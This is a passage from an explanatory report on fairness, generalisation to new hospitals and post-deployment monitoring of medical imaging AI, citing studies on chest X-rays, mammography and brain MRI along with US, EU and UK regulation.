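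A model may use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second network learns to identify the patient's group from the diagnostic model's features. The developer trains the diagnostic model to lower

$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{group}},$$

where $L_{\text{group}}$ is the second network's loss and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The diagnostic model thus earns a lower total by producing features that reveal less about the group. Developers can do the same with the hospital in place of the group, to find features that are stable across sites.

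#### Fairness at home and at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether such methods still help when a model moves to a new population. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together) and six training methods, with 12 settings and three random starting points for each combination. The methods included ordinary training, resampling, worst-group training and two kinds of adversarial training. They then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2023 as *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*.

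The study measured fairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model wrongly cleared ill patients. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. In detecting an enlarged heart, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was 20 points. Worst-group and adversarial training closed that gap on new Boston images, with similar AUROCs.

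On the task of recognising X-rays with no abnormality, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age groups and −0.64 for race.

Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC at the new hospitals, but the fairest models in Boston were not reliably the fairest there. Across 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness at the new hospitals was negative in five and only weakly positive in three more. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lung and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. In the second case, a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would tend to get one of the less fair models at the new hospitals.

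A model can also become unfair when it moves to a new population, even if no one adapts it. A network trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate there, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points in women and only 0.8 in men. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) argues that a model needs a new fairness audit when its patients change, for example from children to adults.

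These results combine changes in equipment with changes in patients. *FairDomain* (2024) separates the two with a dataset that has two kinds of image for each patient. If a model becomes less fair when it moves from one kind to the other, a change in patients can't be the reason.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model before using it on a new population. They froze each network's features and trained a simple classifier to identify the patient's group from them. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model whose features were least predictive of the group led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original population. Adversarial training gave the smallest average gap of the six methods.

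The direction of this result is more convincing than its statistics. The reported p-values, as small as $10^{-117}$, appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 combinations, which share many patients and models. The researchers also chose a new threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the original threshold might see different gaps.

#### Replies to the case for removal

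The later paper *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that removing group information can't improve accuracy when new patients come from the same population as the training patients. With unlimited data, ordinary training uses group information only if it helps to predict the diagnosis. If it helps for the training patients, it also helps for new patients from the same population, so removing it can only lower accuracy. Removal can improve accuracy only where the link between group and diagnosis no longer holds.

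The researchers then created that situation in 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They biased the training data for one group by altering its images, dropping some of its cases or changing its labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removal helped the harmed group only when the bias came from altered images and the groups were easy to tell apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removal made the model less accurate for both groups, probably because the features that revealed the group were also needed for the diagnosis.

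This is consistent with the tests at new hospitals, where the populations did differ. It also explains why closing a gap between groups at the original hospital is weak evidence of improvement, since the gap also closes if the model gets worse for the group it diagnosed more accurately.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that completely removing the differences between groups' features can create new errors. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A perfect model would flag those same percentages. But if the features have the same distribution in both groups, the model must flag the same share of each. If it flags 15% of each, it misses the disease in at least 5% of the first group and falsely flags at least 5% of the second. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference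 in prevalence, here 10 percentage points.

A milder version makes the features alike only among patients with the same diagnosis. The groups can then have different shares of positive results. The researchers tried both versions on Stanford chest X-rays, after removing half of the women who had the condition so that prevalence differed by sex. These are the results for fluid in the lungs:

| | Ordinary training | Features alike in both sexes | Features alike within each diagnosis |
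|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC for identifying sex from the features | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

On these X-rays, both versions narrowed the gap in error rates, although in theory the stricter one can widen it. It did so on some non-medical data, in one case from 0.05 to 0.31. On the X-rays, some information about the group remained, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier successes may also come from partial removal. Weakening a shortcut can help even if removing all information about the group would do harm. The worse calibration matches the results from the Boston models.

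Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, provide another example of partial removal. They used a formula to erase the age, sex and race information that a simple linear classifier could read from the features of two foundation models. Before erasure, BiomedCLIP's rate of calling ill patients healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for people under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. It also moved the rate for patients over 80 from slightly below that of the largest group to slightly above it. For RAD-DINO, the gap between people under 40 and the largest group fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. All of these results were within the Stanford data.

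Evidence from outside data is mixed. *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography* (2024) used a foundation model's features to sort patients into groups when their demographic details were missing, then applied fairness methods to those groups. This reduced gender disparity by 4.4% on data from the training source and 6.2% on outside data, but worked less well for age. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering training images (augmentation) improves fairness and makes race harder for AI to detect.

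### Synthetic images and new patients

If a group is rare, the developer can add artificial images of it, for example by using a generator to darken the skin in photographs of melanomas on lighter skin. This could stop the model from treating skin colour itself as a clue. But artificial images can't supply what the real images lack. If the training data include no melanomas on the soles of the feet, recolouring melanomas from the back will not produce any, and a generator trained on 10 melanomas has only those 10 to learn from. The test set must therefore contain only images of real patients, and the developer should check whether adding artificial images works better than giving the group's real images more weight in training.

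Collecting new cases is the only remedy for a group that is absent from the training data. How a developer collects them matters as much as how many there are. If the 900 extra photographs of dark skin came from a pathology archive and nearly all showed melanoma, the model could learn to associate dark skin, or the archive's camera, with cancer. The developer needs benign lesions from the same source, and preferably several sources for each group.

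*The Case for Local AI Development* argues for building models locally rather than only adapting imported ones. Its example is software that detects tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, in former miners in southern Africa.

### Foundation models

A hospital might need fewer local cases to adapt a foundation model, because the model has already learned from many images. Most of those images come from North America and Europe, so this may not work equally well everywhere.

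#### Brain scans from Africa

Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, tested four foundation models on MRI scans. The first task was to tell people with dementia from healthy people, using 50 Nigerians and 97 Americans. Within each dataset, the researchers repeatedly trained on half the people and tested on the other half. They compared the foundation models with an ordinary network trained from scratch:

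| AUROC for dementia | Nigeria | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BrainIAC, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 3DINO, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| MedSAM2, final layer only | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Medical-SAM2, final layer only | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The second task was to outline brain tumours in 146 scans from sub-Saharan Africa and 150 from the Netherlands. The Dice score measures how well an outline matches the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The researchers also repeated the Dutch experiment with 625 extra training scans:

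| Dice score | Africa, 73 training scans | Netherlands, 75 | Netherlands, 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| BrainIAC | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3DINO | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Neither table shows a consistent disadvantage for the African patients. With training sets of similar size, scores for the two populations differed by at most 0.07 on the tumour task, while the extra scans raised the ordinary network's score by 0.20 and removed the foundation models' advantage over it. A foundation model therefore helped most where data were scarce, as is usual in African hospitals.

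The dementia result is weak evidence because each test used only about 25 Nigerians. The healthy Nigerians also differed greatly in age from those with dementia, so the models may have detected age instead of dementia. The benefit of more training scans is clearer, but the researchers could measure it only in the Dutch data.

The study also doesn't show that a finished model can be used in Africa unchanged. The researchers trained a new classifier or outlining component within each dataset, so the results in the tables show how well a foundation model serves as a starting point for local training. Two of the models did outline tumours without this training. MedSAM2 scored 0.86 on the African scans and 0.82 on the Dutch ones, and Medical-SAM2 scored 0.57 and 0.70. But both needed a box around the tumour, which the researchers derived from the correct outline.

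#### What the features reveal

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on tissue slides from two American cohorts that were new to the foundation models. Classifiers built on four of the models identified where in the body a breast cancer sample came from with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94. On the corresponding lung cancer task, the AUROCs were only 0.63 to 0.65. The task mattered much more than the choice of foundation model. Again, the researchers trained and tested the classifiers on the same cohorts.

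A foundation model used without local training can have the same gaps between patient groups as older models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on five international collections of chest X-rays. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

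The features also contain much of the information that makes shortcuts possible. Askari and Golnari could identify a patient's sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUROC of 1.00, age group with 0.90 and race with 0.78. It may also be possible to identify the hospital from the features, as Zech and colleagues did from X-rays. A developer with images from several hospitals can check by training a simple classifier to identify the hospital from the frozen features. If it succeeds, any diagnostic layer trained on those features can use the hospital as a shortcut, so the proportion of ill patients in the training data should be similar for each hospital.

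### When a local fix does harm elsewhere

A correction that suits one clinic can be dangerous at another. Suppose the two invented clinics share software, and someone applies the general clinic's prevalence correction to both. If a lesion at the referral clinic had a true 50% chance of being melanoma, the software would estimate its risk at 7.5% and, with a threshold of 10%, would not flag it.

Retraining can cause the same problem when clinics have different mixes of patients. Suppose a new version is right 10 percentage points more often for dark-skinned patients and 2 points less often for everyone else. At the general clinic, where 40% of patients have dark skin, overall accuracy rises by 2.8 points. At the referral clinic, where 1% do, it falls by 1.9 points.

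Some fairness fixes are less affected by a change in prevalence than others. Parikh and colleagues prove that if features are alike across groups within each diagnosis, they stay alike when only the prevalence in each group changes. Features that are alike only across whole groups may not. The researchers tested both approaches on non-medical data by increasing the difference in prevalence between groups. In the model that made features alike across whole groups, the gap in how often each group got a positive result grew from 0.02 to 0.19. In the model that made them alike within each diagnosis, the gap in error rates stayed small, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after.

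Evidence from clinics is scarce. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views of a fetus. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and none tested a remedy prospectively on new patients.

Before replacing a model, the developer should test the old and new versions on the same held-back cases from every hospital that will receive the update, and report the results for each group separately. The developer should set the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as 2 points of sensitivity in any group large enough to measure. If the new version fails at one hospital, that hospital can keep the old one, provided the software allows sites to run different versions.

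## Monitoring after deployment and what regulators require

A model that passes every test at a hospital can still fail there a year later, because the patients, equipment and software keep changing. Comparing the model's answers with the patients' diagnoses is the most direct check, but the general clinic in the invented example may not learn of a missed melanoma for months, and may never learn of it if the patient moves away. The clinic has to monitor other things in the meantime.

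| What the clinic can watch | When it is available | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages and the images themselves | At once | The same images now go with different diagnoses |
| The model's output scores | At once | Changes that leave the overall spread of scores alone |
| Alert rate, the share of patients flagged | Within days or weeks | Missed cases of a rare disease |
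| Accuracy on a sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses | After weeks or months | Errors in groups too small to sample well |

### Alert rates

The alert rate takes almost no effort to track. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the model flags 116 of every 1,000 patients at the general clinic, or about 11 of the 96 it sees in a week. The weekly number would vary by chance between about 5 and 17. If a new camera tripled the rate, staff would notice within days.

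The clinic's staff would not notice from the number of alerts if the model began to miss half the melanomas instead of one in ten. Only 20 patients in 1,000 have melanoma, so alerts would fall from 116 to 108 per 1,000 patients, a drop of less than one alert a week. The clinic would need more than a year of data to distinguish that drop from chance.

#### A software upgrade that tripled the recall rate

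*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports a test of Mia, a commercial AI for breast screening, on 55,916 past examinations from the NHS Grampian region of Scotland. The share of women Mia would have recalled for more tests clearly jumped on four of the five mammography machines, at different times, although Mia itself had not changed. The image files showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

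Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. The first human reader's rate barely changed, from 4–7% to 3–8%. Since the upgrades happened at different times, a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the increase. The study used stored images, so the increase affected no one's care, but a clinic using Mia live with the same threshold would have had the same increase in alerts. Setting a separate threshold for each software version lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, and Mia would have found 277 of 303 cancers, compared with the first reader's 261.

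Google's AI also had trouble with the same type of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on that machine and 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic model.

They then ran the system silently at 12 London screening sites, using the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy because cancer outcomes were not yet known. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A stricter threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%, but the rate at the second service was still more than 5 points above the human rate. The team had aimed for a gap of at most 2 points. AUROC, measured for each breast, was 0.98 both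 in the silent run and in earlier data, so the system ranked cases as well as before, but its original threshold did not suit the new sites.

A new version of the AI can also change the results. Larsen et al. (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The older version gave a high risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital should therefore log every update to the AI and to the machines that supply its data, and check the alert rate after each one.

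### Comparing a batch of new patients with earlier ones

Monitoring the alert rate or the average age detects changes only in those quantities. Statistical tests can compare whole images, as when checking for a prevalence shift, which lets them detect differences that nobody thought to record. The tests again need a reference set and a batch of recent images, but no diagnoses.

The reference could be the training data, but a hospital that has already tested the model locally should use the patients from that test. Otherwise the known differences between its patients and the training population would set off the alarm every time.

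One such test trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart:

1. Split the reference images and the new images into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training parts to say which set an image came from.
3. Try it on the test parts. If both sets come from the same population, it can only guess.
4. Raise an alarm if it does better than guessing would explain.

With 100 test images from each set, a guessing classifier would get 113 or more of the 200 right less than 5% of the time, so 113 is a reasonable alarm level. With 1,000 from each set, the alarm level is 1,038 of 2,000. The larger test can detect a difference even when the classifier is right only 52% of the time.

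Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on similarity. A function $k$ gives 1 to two identical patients and close to 0 to two very different ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are reference patients and $z$ and $z'$ are new ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)].$$

If the two sets come from the same population, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If similarity averages 0.7 within each set but only 0.5 between them, the MMD is 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, analysts shuffle the patients between the two sets many times, recalculate the MMD each time, and raise an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. MMD can detect changes that leave the average the same. If the reference patients are all 50 years old and the new ones are half 30 and half 70, the average age is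 the same but the MMD is not zero.

#### The window and the false-alarm rate

The batch of recent patients usually covers a fixed period, called the window. A short window contains too few patients for the test to detect subtle changes, but a long one delays the alarm, partly because it mixes images from before the change with those from after it. The general clinic sees about 190 patients in two weeks and needs five weeks to collect 500.

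The false-alarm rate applies to each test, so testing more often produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% rate gives two or three false alarms a year, and one with a 1% rate gives about one every two years. If the clinic tests daily with a two-week window, successive batches share most of their patients, so false alarms tend to come in runs.

### How many images a test needs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, measured this on 130,486 photographs of the retina from California. They trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease, simulated changes in the patients or the images, and counted how often each test raised an alarm. The false-alarm rate was 5%. These are the results for the classifier test:

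| All new images come from | Training images per set | Test images per set | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs too poor to grade, absent from the reference | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100 | 100% |
| Photographs of adequate but not good quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Asian patients, or patients of African descent | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients, the majority in the reference | 2,000 | 500 | Nearly 100% |
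| Women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

The classifier test did best overall. It was better at detecting changes in image quality than both MMD, which used a neural network to learn the similarity function, and a simpler test that compared only the grading model's outputs. The simpler test has the advantage of needing no training on the new images.

Apart from the ungradable photographs, none of these images would look unusual on its own, because the reference data contained others like it. A detector that checks one patient at a time would therefore flag few of them.

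The simulated changes were also extreme, such as a sudden switch to all-female patients. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested partial changes on chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system near Toronto, using MMD. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected an increase in the share of men only when it reached 40%. With 500 images it never did, and the general clinic would need almost ten months to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers could not explain. An increase of 5% in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%.

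### An alarm is not a loss of accuracy

In the retinal study, a change in the ratio of women to men was the hardest to detect, but it would have done little harm because the grading model found 66% of the disease that needed referral in both sexes. A shift towards patients with other eye diseases was easy to detect, and the model's sensitivity was higher for them (82%, against 58% for patients without), although its specificity was slightly lower. Sensitivity varied more by ethnicity, from 50% in Native American patients to 79% in Indian patients, but the 50% figure is rough because the test set had only 261 images from Native American patients. Koch and colleagues conclude that detecting shifts is not enough to monitor performance, and that an alarm should start an investigation.

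Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. In their collection of 239,235 X-rays, a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave, with some delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings it detects, stayed about the same, so a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed the change. An average over known findings cannot show how a model performs on a disease it has no output for. Averaging also hid smaller changes. When the researchers altered the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings moved more.

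These tests will also miss some harmful changes. They cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as a new definition of sepsis, and they can miss a change confined to a small group when the batch is made up mostly of other patients.

#### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. Their model predicts death within two weeks rather than a diagnosis, but the monitoring problem is the same. They applied MMD to the model's outputs, using a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

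A change in how often doctors order a test can affect a model more than a change in the test itself. Two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, and the monitor found shifts. After those shifts, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower.

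The choice of window affected whether a shift was detected during COVID-19. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

The team also found in simulation that retraining the model after each alarm from the monitor worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays per test, a 1% false-alarm rate and the latest 60 days of data for each update. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

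The paper reports that updating the model raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving it alone, which is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the original would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups the paper describes. The finding that updates triggered by alarms helped may still be right, but a hospital shouldn't plan on a gain that large. This kind of updating also depends on outcomes that arrive quickly. Deaths within two weeks are known in time for an update based on the last 60 days, but many melanomas would not be.

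### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Several methods try to go further and estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled patients. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases from the original population, for example 900 right out of 1,000.
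2. Find the confidence level that the same share of those cases exceeds. If 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.72, the level is 0.72.
3. Count how many new patients exceed that level. If 800 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

On standard collections of photographs and other data, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the new population much as they were in the old one. Many of the models described earlier break this assumption, because their confidence stays high while they get more answers wrong.

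Any method that estimates accuracy from only photographs and model outputs must assume something about how the diagnoses relate to the images. Suppose two clinics have identical photographs but the diagnoses behind them differ. The model gives the same outputs at both, so the method gives the same estimate, even if the true accuracy is 90% at one clinic and 70% at the other.

The general clinic would care most about sensitivity, but small errors in the model's probabilities can make the estimate of sensitivity badly wrong. If the probabilities are right, their sum is the expected number of melanomas. Suppose the model flags 100 patients with an average predicted risk of 18% and clears 900 with an average predicted risk of 0.2%. The expected result is 18 melanomas found and 1.8 missed, for an estimated sensitivity of 91%. If the true risk among the cleared patients is 1%, the model has missed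 9 and sensitivity is 67%, but the clinic can't tell this from the unlabelled data.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It reports that models' confidence scores tend to be too high, especially when some diagnoses are rare. Its tool, MOVAL, corrects confidence separately for each diagnosis and combines several such corrections. It can then estimate measures other than accuracy, including AUROC. The tests covered ordinary and medical images with acquisition shifts. They do not show that MOVAL would detect a change in how the diagnosis is made, and by the argument above it could not.

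### Confirming a sample of diagnoses

The clinic can avoid these assumptions by confirming the diagnosis for a sample of its patients, including some chosen at random from those the model cleared. If it confirms only the flagged patients, it will learn how many alerts were false but not how many cases the model missed.

Of every 1,000 patients, the clinic might biopsy or refer the 116 the model flags and follow up 90 of the 884 it clears. Each of the 90 represents about ten cleared patients, so one melanoma among them suggests the model missed about ten. If the clinic finds none, the true rate among cleared patients could still be as high as 3%, or about 29 missed melanomas. The clinic has to build up the sample over many months before it can learn much about sensitivity.

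The labelled sample must also reflect the current mix of patients, as Kore and colleagues point out. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, and the hospital keeps labelling a sample that is 90% male because its patients once were. Accuracy on the sample is 88%, but if half the patients are now women, the true figure is 80%. The hospital could use a test for shifts in the inputs to detect the change and redraw its sample. If continuous labelling is too expensive, it can use the same test to decide when to pay for a new round.

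Small groups are the hardest to monitor. Kelly and colleagues found that two months of data from two screening services were too little to draw conclusions about fairness. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. As with testing before launch, most hospitals would have to pool their results. For monitoring, they would do this through the manufacturer or a national programme.

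### What regulators require

Regulators make the manufacturer responsible for most of the monitoring, since it sells to many hospitals and can collect data from all of them. The details differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and all three were changing their rules in late 2026.

#### United States

The main document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still a draft, dated January 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as covering both what developers should submit before a device goes on sale and how they should maintain the device afterwards. The draft recommends that developers describe the patients in their training and test data, report performance for relevant groups and explain how they will monitor the device. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft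 is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even final FDA guidance does not bind developers.

The FDA's final guidance on updating models, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer specifies future changes, such as retraining on new data, and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. This matters for monitoring because detecting a problem is of limited use if the fix has to wait for another review.

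The FDA is at an earlier stage with devices built on generative AI. In August, it issued a discussion paper to gather views on monitoring after sale, among other topics (FDA, 2026), and it plans to publish draft guidance.

Disclosure is poor. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with information on age. The FDA may have seen more than the public did, but a hospital can't use unpublished information to check whether patients like its own were in the data.

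#### European Union

Of the two EU laws that apply to AI-enabled medical devices, the Medical Device Regulation is already in force. As Koch and colleagues explain, it requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its life, correct problems and inform the authorities when they take corrective action. It does not prescribe a particular statistical test.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that an outside body must assess for safety. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Article 13 requires instructions that describe, where appropriate, the data used and the system's performance for specific groups. Article 26 gives hospitals their own duties, including monitoring the system according to those instructions.

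None of these three articles applies to medical devices yet. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the date they start to apply to devices has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Another law firm, Steptoe, reports that the amendments making this change are in force.

Some of the duties may be narrowed before then. The amending text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits. They could affect the articles on data and instructions, but not Article 26 or Article 72, which requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

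#### United Kingdom

Rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor the devices they sell and report serious incidents. These rules cover medical devices in general, and more specific rules for AI are still being planned. In September 2026 the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published an independent commission's recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

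The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Acceptance does not make them law. The MHRA also opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for working through regulatory problems with developers. This phase will focus on monitoring after sale.

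#### Unfamiliar patients

Neither the rules in force in these three places nor the FDA's guidance expressly requires a model to detect when a patient is unlike those in its training data. The AI Act comes closest. Article 14 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, but it doesn't require the system itself to flag an unfamiliar patient or withhold its answer. A developer can therefore sell a model that gives a confident diagnosis for any image it receives, if the device meets the other requirements.
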